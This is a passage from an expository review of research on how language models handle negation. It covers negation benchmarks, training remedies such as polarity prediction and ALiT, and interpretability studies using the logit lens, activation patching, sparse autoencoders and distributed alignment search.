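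Sullivan then trained the models on sentences with a few prefixes and tested them on sentences with more. Their average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Prefixes in the test | No extra training | Trained on 1 | Trained on 1 and 2 | Trained on 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 39 | | |
| 3 | 36 | 86 | 32 | |
| 4 | 84 | 39 | 95 | 35 |
| 5 | 32 | 82 | 32 | 91 |
| 6 | 86 | 43 | 95 | 35 |

Without extra training, the models did well on even numbers of prefixes and got about a third right on odd numbers. This is what would happen if they ignored the prefixes, because they would still be right on the third of pairs whose label never changes. After training on one prefix, they treated any number of prefixes as one. After training on one and two, they treated any larger number as two.

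Only the three RoBERTa models eventually learned to alternate. After training on one to five prefixes, they got more than 90% right on both six and seven. But what they had learned depended on the wording. When Sullivan replaced "it is not true that" with "it is false that", one of them failed on anything longer than two prefixes and the other two became erratic from five onwards. The training had weakened the models' connection between the two phrases, with the similarity of their vectors for "not true" and "false" falling from 0.996 to between 0.27 and 0.71.

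People rarely write sentences with six stacked negations, so failing to count them matters little in practice. The results without extra training matter more, because they suggest that the models ignored a plain statement that something is not true. Sullivan did not test the kind of model used in chatbots.

### Predicting whether a negation comes next

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* proposes a remedy that needs no labelled data. The researchers took about 6.4 million pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, showed BERT and RoBERTa only the first sentence of each pair, and trained them to predict whether the second would contain "not", "n't" or "never". They call this task next sentence polarity prediction. For instance, after "The weather report showed sunny skies", the next sentence might be "But it didn't stay that way". The task is meant to teach a model which situations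 lead people to deny something.

The signal is weak, since a simple classifier in Tan and Blanco's experiment guessed right about 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* also proposes a second task, in which the model sees both sentences and judges whether the second follows the first. In half of the cases, a program has added a negation to the second sentence or removed one from it. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images". The researchers checked 100 of the program's changes and found that 96 were correct.

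They stopped after at most a million pairs, then trained the models on CondaQA as usual. The results for RoBERTa-large, in percent, were:

| Extra training | Items right | Groups right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 29.6 |
| Predicting whether a negation follows | 67.3 | 33.5 |
| Judging whether the second sentence follows | 68.0 | 34.0 |
| Both | 68.3 | 34.8 |

People get 81.6% of groups right, and RoBERTa-large started 52 points behind them. Polarity prediction narrowed the gap by about four points and the two tasks together narrowed it by about five, leaving roughly nine tenths of it. The smaller RoBERTa gained more with polarity prediction, rising from 2.4% of groups to 16.9%, but remained far behind people.

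The method did better on the negated facts from Wikidata. Polarity prediction cut the smaller BERT's errors from 22.3% to 6.9%, compared with 11.9% for Hosseini and colleagues' penalties, and hardly affected its accuracy on plain facts. However, a model can avoid errors on that test by giving any other answer after "not", including a nonsensical one.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement on CondaQA comes from learning about negation. Tan and Blanco repeated polarity prediction with their list of 214 negation cues. Their best version, which used only words with negative affixes such as "unable", raised RoBERTa-large's score from 54.1% to 68.0% of items. But when they instead gave it ordinary next-sentence training on affirmative text, it reached 63.9%. About ten of the fourteen points could therefore have come from further training of any kind, although the same training lowered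 the scores of the other three models they tried. RoBERTa-large's starting score also varied, from 12.7% of groups in their experiment to 29.6% in the earlier one, a difference three times as large as the gain from both tasks together.

Newer models have so far benefited little from the same affix training. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose from 14.8% of groups to 15.3%.

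## Why models complete "an animal that is not an amphibian" wrongly

Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is", a model may well continue with "frog". The tests described so far record only a model's answers, so they give only indirect evidence of why it goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked inside the models and found that the middle layers do compute something like "not an amphibian", but attention heads a few layers later shift the answer back towards "frog".

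### The right direction but the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, and GPT-4 supplied as many again. The topics range from insects and festivals to operating systems. They put each of the 162 questions into four templates, which made 648 pairs of prompts. The amphibian question looks like this:

- Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:
- An animal that is not an amphibian is
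- Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is
- What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is

In the positive version, "indeed" replaces "not", so the two prompts line up word for word. In this example, the right answer is "frog" for the positive prompt and "dog" for the negated one. A model passes if it gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, even if it ranks some third word above both.

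The six models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, each with roughly 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues used models without instruction training because they wanted to study what ordinary training on text produces. The models got only 45 to 58% of the negated prompts right, compared with 92 to 97% of the positive ones.

To measure how far "not" moves a model, the researchers used the logit difference. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had used the same measure to study how a small model, GPT-2 Small, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For a prompt P and two candidate answers a and b, it is

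$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \mathrm{logit}(a \mid P) - \mathrm{logit}(b \mid P)$$

Let P₊ be the positive prompt with its answer y₊ ("frog"), and P₋ the negated prompt with its answer y₋ ("dog"). The model is right about the negated prompt if Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) is above zero. It is sensitive to the negation if

$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) - \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+) > 0$$

With these invented logits, for example, a model is sensitive but still wrong:

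| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The "not" has moved the model five points towards "dog", but the model still ranks "frog" higher. The six models met the sensitivity condition in 95 to 98% of pairs.

To test whether any two words could produce such a shift, Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with random words 500 times for each model. The average shift almost never reached that of the real answers. They also rescored the models with several right and wrong answers per prompt, in case the results depended on the choice of "dog". Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below the scores on positive prompts.

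The training history of OLMo 2 suggests that a model can score near 50% for reasons other than guessing. Zhou and colleagues tested snapshots of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then rose again and levelled off. If it had only been guessing, its accuracy would have stayed near 50%. OLMo 2 probably first learned to associate amphibians with frogs, and only later learned to override that association in some negated prompts.

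### Switching off late attention heads

If the association wins late in the computation, an earlier reading of the model should give better answers. Researchers can take such a reading with the logit lens. A model normally multiplies its running total by the output matrix W_U only after the last layer. The logit lens does this after an earlier layer ℓ:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In five of the six models, the best early reading got 59% to 62% of the negated prompts right, more than any model's final output did.

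The logit lens skips everything in the later layers, including the MLPs. To test the attention heads alone, Zhou and colleagues left the MLPs running and disabled the heads from a chosen layer onwards. They restricted each of these heads to the first token and the current one, so that it could no longer bring in information about "amphibian". They call the method attention sink ablation because heads with nothing useful to move often put most of their weight on the first token, which is therefore called an attention sink.

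Setting each head's output to zero would be simpler, but Wang and colleagues had found that this gives noisy results, possibly because later parts of a model rely on a head's average output. A head that draws mainly on the first token is at least behaving as heads often do in normal use.

With one answer per prompt and all heads on, the models had scored 45 to 58% on negated prompts. The fourth column of this table gives their scores on the same test with the late heads off. The third column gives the more lenient scores with several answers per prompt and all heads on (all scores in percent):

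| Model | Best early reading | Heads on, several answers | Late heads off, one answer | Heads off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral | 61.6 | 52.8 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |

On the one-answer test, every model gained about six points or more. The evidence for a shortcut is strongest for Llama and Mistral, which scored 13 points higher with their late heads off than under the lenient scoring. For the two Qwen models, the lenient scoring alone helped about as much as switching off heads did. These figures don't show how the Qwen models would do with both changes at once.

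The operation reduces accuracy only slightly on positive prompts, where accuracy at the cut-off layer was already close to normal. The later heads slightly improve accuracy on positive prompts and reduce it on negated ones. Training may produce these heads because they help on positive prompts. Text that mentions amphibians will mention frogs more often than dogs, so a head that promotes "frog" after "amphibian" usually improves the prediction.

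Even so, this is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. About a third of the answers were still wrong, compared with the half that random guessing would get wrong. The best cut-off layer also differs between models, and the researchers found it by trying every layer on the test prompts, which slightly inflates the results. All the prompts were short factual questions, and the same heads may be useful in longer texts, for example by carrying over a name from an earlier paragraph.

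In Llama, Zhou and colleagues also disabled the heads in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14, rose around layer 17, and hardly changed near the end of the model. So the heads that Llama needs for negation come just before the ones that interfere with it.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* describes a similar conflict in models told not to mention a word. Early layers suppressed the word, while a few attention heads in the middle layers amplified it.

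### Two ways to compute "not an amphibian"

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, it produces a list of candidate animals, and attention heads then lower the scores of those related to "amphibian". Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a vector for the whole phrase "not an amphibian", which directly raises the scores of animals that fit. For "not a gas", construction would raise the scores of "solid" and "liquid", while suppression would only lower the scores of words related to gas.

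Some attention heads do suppress words. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of an earlier word when the model is about to repeat it. Wang and colleagues found heads in the same model that lowered the logit of the correct name in their sentences about Mary and John. They speculated that such heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues looked for both processes in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They first took the vector at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", reduced it to two numbers, and checked whether a straight line could separate the negated prompts from the positive ones. By layer 4, a line separated them almost perfectly, so information about "not" had reached the word it negates. Both hypotheses require this step, but it is a modest one that an attention head could achieve by simply copying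 information from nearby words.

#### Path patching

The next step was to find which layers carry the negation to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The basic technique is activation patching, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *PatchLens*. They run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and save the vector at one layer and one word. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and paste in the saved vector at the same layer. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the vector contained enough information to produce the new answer.

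Wang and colleagues developed a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what one part of a model sends directly to another. This leaves out effects that pass through other attention heads on the way. Zhou and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Run the model on the positive prompt and save what the attention heads add at the last position.
2. Run it on the negated prompt, but replace the heads' output in a few neighbouring layers with the saved version.
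3. Keep the attention weights in all other layers as they were, and let the MLPs respond to the change.
4. Count how often the preferred answer flips from "dog" to "frog".

In both models, the middle layers mattered most. A flip is slightly ambiguous, though, because the saved output may both lack the evidence for "dog" and contain evidence for "frog". Attention sink ablation only removes information, and the middle layers mattered most there too.

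#### Reading the attention heads with the logit lens

Path patching traces the negation through the model but doesn't show how the model represents it, so Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of the attention heads at the last position. For something that is not a gas, the heads promoted "solid"; for "not in Asia", "America"; and for places not near the ocean, "inland". None of these words appears in the prompt, and "inland" isn't a possible answer, so the heads seem to carry the meaning of the negated phrase and not just a finished answer.

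To count such cases, the researchers listed the ten most promoted words in each layer from 10 to 18, and another language model judged which of them related to the negated phrase. It found at least one such word in more than 80% of the prompts. Among the ten most suppressed words, it found ones related to the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in just over 30% of the prompts. In Llama, both counts peaked at layer 14, the same layer that the ablation had identified.

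The logit lens has known weaknesses. It assumes that a vector in the middle of a model is in the format the output matrix requires, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this may not be true. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers can overwrite what the lens shows, and that a model may use information that never appears among the top words. The lens results here are more convincing because they agree with results from the two methods that intervene in the model.

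#### Sparse autoencoders

The last stage takes place in the MLPs, which turn a general idea such as "solid" into a specific answer such as "metal". The output of an MLP is a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites such a list, x, as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

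Each d_j is a dictionary entry, a vector with the same number of components as x. The coefficient z_j is the amount of that entry in the sum, and it is zero for almost all entries. The network learns a dictionary that closely reproduces the original vectors, using as few entries as possible for each one. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable concept.

Zhou and colleagues scored each entry by how much more it favoured "dog" over "frog" on the negated prompt than on the positive one. They then used the logit lens to see which words the top entries promoted. One entry promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for "operating systems that are not open source", another promoted "metal" and "silver" for "not gases", and a third promoted "plastic" and "trash" for "not biodegradable". The words these entries suppressed mostly made no sense, which is also evidence for construction.

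The researchers found few attractive examples like these. Among roughly 20 prompts with 50 entries each, they found 13 interpretable entries that promoted fitting words, and these came from eight prompts. In the other cases, the entries were unreadable or the autoencoder's reconstruction lacked the important part of the vector.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise wider doubts about the tool in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random ones. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did equally well when the researchers used them to edit a model's behaviour. An entry that promotes "Windows" and ".exe" therefore does not prove that the model itself has a separate component for that concept.

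### How far construction dominates

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods and that construction plays the larger part. The evidence that construction happens is good, because words like "inland" are hard to explain otherwise. The claim that it dominates is less secure, because it rests largely on the comparison between 80% and 30%.

One problem is that far more words fit "not a gas" than "gas", so a judging model that looks through 90 promoted words per prompt has a good chance of finding a match. Its instructions were to ignore weak evidence, but they included a worked example in which "Remaining" counted as a sign of "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. "America" might also turn up for a question about countries even without the "not".

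The other problem is that the count covers only heads that actively lower a word's score. A head could also suppress "frog" by giving less weight to "amphibian" and so fetching less information about frogs. The logit lens would then show a weaker push towards "frog" but not necessarily a push against it. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from the same year, found that when a factual statement contained a negation, the models gave less weight to the words that name its subject. Yoon and colleagues likewise explain negation mainly by weaker retrieval of the original answer, together with a boost for a few favoured alternatives.

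The studies agree on the earlier steps. *How Language Models Compute Negation* also found that a model first merges the negation with other information in the prompt, and that the result reaches the last position in the middle-to-late layers. Neither account has the model choosing an answer first and then reversing it at the end.

The disagreement about later steps may partly be due to the prompts. Zhou and colleagues used only prompts of the form "an X that is not Y", where "not Y" often has an obvious positive counterpart, such as "solid" for "not a gas", whereas "not the capital of Spain" has none. They did not test other kinds of negation, such as "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody", and they compared only single-token answers, so the results give little evidence of how a model handles negation in a longer reply.

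The detailed analysis also covers only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the sparse autoencoder work covers only Llama. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced negation to a small, consistent set of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but that model has only 12 layers. The six models Zhou and colleagues studied had no instruction training either, and such training could change the balance between the heads that carry the negation and those that promote "frog".

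## Why models answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain

The prompts that Zhou and colleagues used include the word "amphibian" to specify what the model should avoid. But "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to use its own knowledge to rule it out. Yoon and colleagues built a large test from questions like this one. They then looked for the parts of a model that change its answer from "Madrid" to another city, and tried to find out why those parts often fail.

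### Plain and negated questions from six collections

The questions come from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover real facts, such as the capital of India. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds cover invented people and come with documents to read. GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures, such as the color of a shirt. A program negated each question in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means".

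GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, unambiguous and a denial of the whole original statement. Removing the pairs that failed left 105,048 of the 126,756. Most pairs that failed the last check contained "never", because "never" adds an idea of time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

Yoon and colleagues scored the models in three steps, each applied only to the cases that passed the one before:

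1. Original accuracy is the share of plain questions that the model answers correctly.
2. The answer change rate is the share of those questions where the model gives a different answer after the negation. A synonym counts as the same answer.
3. Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that are of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals.

Across the eight models, the average change rate ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 62.6% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion. In other words, the models repeated a correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases. These are the results for the two closed models, in percent:

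| Collection | Luna, answer changed | Luna, right kind | Claude Sonnet 5, answer changed | Claude Sonnet 5, right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 55.3 | 92.3 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| RippleEdits | 43.6 | 89.5 | 51.0 | 97.0 |
| PhantomWiki | 39.1 | 95.4 | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| SynthWorlds | 31.6 | 100.0 | 34.9 | 92.1 |
| GQA | 61.4 | 97.5 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| PTR | 57.1 | 98.4 | 68.6 | 99.4 |
| Average | 48.0 | 95.5 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

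Luna answered 52.3% of the plain questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 54.3%, so only about half of the questions count towards the change rate. Out of 1,000 plain questions, Luna would get about 523 right. When asked the negated versions of those, it would repeat its answer on about 272 and change it on about 251. About 240 of the new answers would be of the right kind.

The averages weight every collection equally, although SynthWorlds has 840 pairs and PopQA has 37,426. Without SynthWorlds, Luna's change rate would be 51% and Claude Sonnet 5's 65%. The third score also doesn't measure whether the new answer is true. If someone is both an actor and a singer, a model passes by switching from "actor" to "singer" when "not" is added, though both answers are then wrong. In PhantomWiki, Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions with more than one right answer.

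Luna graded all the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers agreed with Luna 98% of the time on whether an answer was a repeat, but they checked only answers from a Gemma model.

### Could a model take the "not" for a slip?

Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and give the answer the person probably wanted. People sometimes do something similar with odd sentences. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which a reader may take to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake more often when it had to do sums at the same time. So did the 14 people in the final sample, but even while doing sums they understood 75% of the implausible sentences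 correctly, compared with 82% of the plausible ones.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested a closer parallel in *The Riddle Riddle*. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. The researchers changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. On 30 riddles altered in this way, people were right 80.5% of the time, and nine language models with extended reasoning switched off were right 50.7% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew. The models did worse on the altered version of a riddle when they could recite more of the original, which suggests that they were recalling a familiar answer rather than correcting a supposed mistake in the question.

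Three of the researchers reviewed 240 negated questions from the negation test and agreed that nearly all were grammatical and unambiguous. They applied the same criteria as Luna, whose instructions were to judge grammar and not naturalness. Nobody asked people to answer the questions, so these checks don't show how often a person would say "Madrid".

Treating the negation as the questioner's slip may explain some of the answers that repeat the excluded name, but probably not most of them. "By no means" is hard to read as a typing error. Llama 3.1 and Mistral also chose the excluded name in most of Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, where "Who did not ...?" is ordinary exam wording.

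Repeats would be more worrying if the two closed models had reasoned before they answered, but Yoon and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings. They print the prompts they gave the judge, but not the ones they gave the models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, these models reason at medium effort by default, but developers can turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives high effort as that model's default, and the company's *Migration guide* explains how to disable its thinking.

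Neither model was its maker's best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* compares Luna to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families, and Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as a legacy model.

### Confident answers and favourite answers

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. For the six open models, Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

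Models also favoured certain answers after a negation, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. A model that favours Paris will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain, but badly when asked what is not the capital of France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and collection, adding a negation changed the answer less often when the original answer was also the favoured one. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34.2% of those cases and 53.2% of the others.

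Part of this difference may come from how the favourite is defined. It is the answer that a model gives most often to negated questions of one type, apparently including its repeats, so repeating "Paris" often enough can make "Paris" the model's favourite. Evidence from inside the models supports the bias more strongly.

### Tracing "not" with activation patching

To follow the negation through the model, Yoon and colleagues used activation patching, which pastes values saved from one run into another. They replaced only what the attention heads carry from one group of words to one position:

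$$\tilde{o} = o - c_{\text{current}} + c_{\text{paired}}$$

Here o is the total output of the attention heads at that position, c_current is the part that comes from the chosen words, and c_paired is the corresponding part from the other version of the question. Everything else stays as it was.

To measure the effect, they used the gap g between the log-probabilities of the alternative ("Paris") and the original answer ("Madrid"). When they patch values from the plain question into the negated one, the shift is

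$$\text{shift} = \frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{plain}}}$$

Suppose the gap is −4 for the plain question and 2 for the negated one. If patching lowers the negated question's gap to 0.5, the shift is 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. A shift of 100% would completely undo the negation's effect on the gap.

Their main analysis uses 1,540 pairs on which the 12-billion Gemma model had successfully changed its answer. These were the largest effects:

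| Path | Layers (of 48) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From "the capital of" to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| From "not" straight to the last token | | 1.3% |

So the negation mostly reaches the last token indirectly. It first changes the model's vectors for "the capital of", and these affect the last token about 14 layers later. The rest of the prompt, apart from "Spain", had as large an effect on the last token as "the capital of" did. The path from "Spain" matters instead because the last token starts to attend less to that word.

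Each row comes from a separate experiment, so the table doesn't prove that the steps form a single chain. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several versions of patching and found that the choice of method can also affect such results.

### The negation signal

The information that reaches the last token could already be a specific answer, such as "Paris", or only a general instruction to answer differently. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the plain question's vector at the last token from the negated question's vector, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They call this average the negation signal. At layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the negation signal, although the questions had different answers. Specific answers would have pointed in a different direction for each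 question, so most of the information seems to be general.

They then subtracted the signal from the last token of negated questions and counted how often the original answer came back:

| Model | Without the subtraction | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.6% | 19.7% |

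The single-signal account fits Gemma well but the other two models poorly. Layer 24 was a bad choice for Llama. In a later experiment at layer 14, the subtraction moved the gap by 21%, but the original answer still came back in only 21% of cases.

### How the signal produces another answer

After the signal arrives, three things change in the later layers. Most clearly, the model retrieves less information about the original answer. In successful cases, one attention head in layer 31 of the larger Gemma model put 36.3% of its attention on words like "Spain" in the plain question, but only 8.6% in the negated one. That head has little effect on its own, since restoring what it normally retrieves from "Spain" moved the gap by only 0.8%. Restoring the full output of five heads that changed a lot under negation moved it by 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

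Other heads attend more to category words such as "the capital of". According to Yoon and colleagues, these heads keep the answer within the right category without favouring any particular city. But in their appendix, removing the output of one of these heads made the original answer more likely and the alternative less likely, so that head must also help to make "Madrid" less likely.

The last change is in the MLPs, where certain neurons promote particular alternatives. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying the change in its activity by how sensitive the gap was to that neuron. The top 1% of neurons accounted for 39.7% of the total influence in favour of the alternative. Resetting 256 neurons to their values in the plain question moved the gap by 24.7%, while resetting random neurons moved it by 0.1%. The neurons tended to promote similar candidates within a category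 whatever the original answer was, which would explain why models favour certain alternatives.

The neurons also suppress the original answer. Doubling their response to negation lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26 on average, equivalent to dividing its probability by almost 4,000. The alternative's probability also fell, by a factor of about three. It became more likely than the original answer mainly because the original's probability fell so much more.

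In a further experiment on PopQA and RippleEdits, removing the signal brought back the original answer in 56.6% of cases. When the researchers also set the selected heads and neurons back to their usual values for a negated question, the figure dropped to 17.4%. Much of the signal's effect therefore passes through these heads and neurons.

### Separating the category from the answer

Patching a whole vector can't show whether the model keeps the idea of "a city" while it gives up on "Madrid". For this, Yoon and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). A concept rarely has one number in a vector to itself and is more often a weighted mixture of many. DAS searches for mixtures, or directions, that have a chosen effect when one swaps only the part of the vector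 that lies along them:

$$\tilde{h} = h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

Here h is the vector for one question, h′ is the vector for another, and the columns of U are the directions.

An example with two-number vectors shows how the swap works. Let h be (5, 0), h′ be (0, 10), and let U contain the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The amount of h along this direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and the amount of h′ is 8. The swap therefore adds 5 units of the direction, or (3, 4), to h, which gives (8, 4). This vector has 8 units along the direction, like h′, and the same component at right angles to it as h.

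To find the directions, U, the researchers ran a model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and swapped in the component along U from "What is the capital of France?". They adjusted U, but not the model, until the swap made "Paris" as likely as possible. The result was a small space that represents the choice between answers in the same category. They found a second space, which represents the category itself, by pairing questions from different categories and rewarding any answer from the new category.

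Each space had only four directions. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, swapping the answer component moved the preference between two answers by 32% to 38%, depending on the category. In Llama, the same swap moved the preference by 9% to 14%. Random directions had almost no effect in either model.

They then compared plain and negated questions. Negation left the category component largely the same but changed the answer component. Within a category, the change was in much the same direction whatever the original answer was, and it favoured the answer the model was already biased towards. In a model biased towards "Paris", negation would therefore give a similar push towards "Paris" whether the question was about Spain or France.

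DAS can mislead because it selects directions for their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that DAS and other common methods often create vectors unlike the model's natural ones. Comparing the results with random directions doesn't rule out either problem. The conclusion about favourites is safer than the rest, since the neurons and the models' answers both support it.

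### Why the correction fails

When a model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In failed cases, the head in layer 31 still put 17.2% of its attention on words like "Spain" after the negation, about twice as much as in successful cases. Yoon and colleagues tried to strengthen the changes in 606 cases where the larger Gemma model had repeated its answer. The model still repeated it in 94.9% of these cases when they blocked what five heads retrieved from the answer words, in 58.6% when they doubled the neurons' response, and in 57.6% when they did both. Strengthening the changes can therefore prevent many repeats, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the neurons.

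The researchers conclude that the correction is often too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. There is good evidence that the correction is weaker in failed cases, but the only evidence that support for the original answer is stronger in those cases is the link with confidence. When the researchers measured how much the selected heads supported the original answer in the plain question, they found no model with greater support in failed cases, and in the smaller Gemma model support was clearly lower in those cases.

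They also contrast the models with people, who, according to classical accounts, first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. They didn't test people, and they acknowledge later work suggesting that people process negation less sequentially.

The construction account, in which a model builds a vector for the whole negated phrase, describes a somewhat different task. That vector depends on what the phrase excludes, whereas the push that Yoon and colleagues found hardly depends on the excluded answer. Both can be true because a default answer such as "Paris" is correct for almost any country when the question is what is not its capital, but no single default would work for all the prompts about amphibians, gases and operating systems.

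The explanations of failure are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues blame late attention heads that counteract a correct negation, while Yoon and colleagues say the correction itself is too weak. A head that keeps attending to "Spain" when it should stop fits either explanation. But cutting off five such heads barely helped, whereas Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by disabling all the attention heads from a certain layer onwards. Either the interference is spread over many heads, or it matters less for questions like the one about Spain. Running both experiments on the same questions would help decide between these possibilities.

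### Training a model to exaggerate its own correction

If the correction points the right way but is too weak, training could simply make it stronger. This is the idea behind Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose. It begins with the logits that the untrained model gives for the plain and negated versions of a question, and extends the change between them:

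$$\text{target}(\beta) = \text{logit}_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(\text{logit}_{\text{negated}} - \text{logit}_{\text{plain}})$$

At β = 1, the target is the model's usual output for the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change. ALiT uses the smallest β of at least 1 at which another token beats the original answer by a required margin.

Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and the negated question gives them 8 and 7. The negation has lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1, but the model still answers "Madrid". With a required margin of 2, β has to be 2:

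| | "Madrid" | "Paris" | "Paris" minus "Madrid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Negated question (β = 1) | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Target (β = 2) | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The margin is a fixed multiple, α, of the top answer's lead in the plain question, so it grows with the model's confidence. "Madrid" leads by 4, so a margin of 2 means α is 0.5. The experiments used an α of 1, which would require a margin of 4 and a β of about 2.7 here.

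They convert the target logits into probabilities and train the model to match them at the first token of its answer. A second penalty discourages changes in the model's answers to plain questions. Nobody has to supply a correct alternative, because the target comes from the model's own logits.

Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training, which Hosseini and colleagues had tried on BERT, only penalises the original answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one.

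These are the results, in percent, on the five collections that the model was not trained on. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category. The last column is the product of the first two, which is the share of initially correct questions where the model switched to an answer of the right kind.

| Method | Answer changed | Right kind | Diversity | Changed to the right kind |
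|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 45 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 83 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 86 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 52 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 52 |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost stop the repeats, but over 40% of the new answers are of the wrong kind. This fits the training objectives, since unlikelihood training doesn't train the model towards any particular alternative, and DPO can succeed by making "Madrid" much less likely without making any other city more likely. On PopQA, only 54.0% of the changed answers were of the right kind after unlikelihood training, and 42.8% after DPO.

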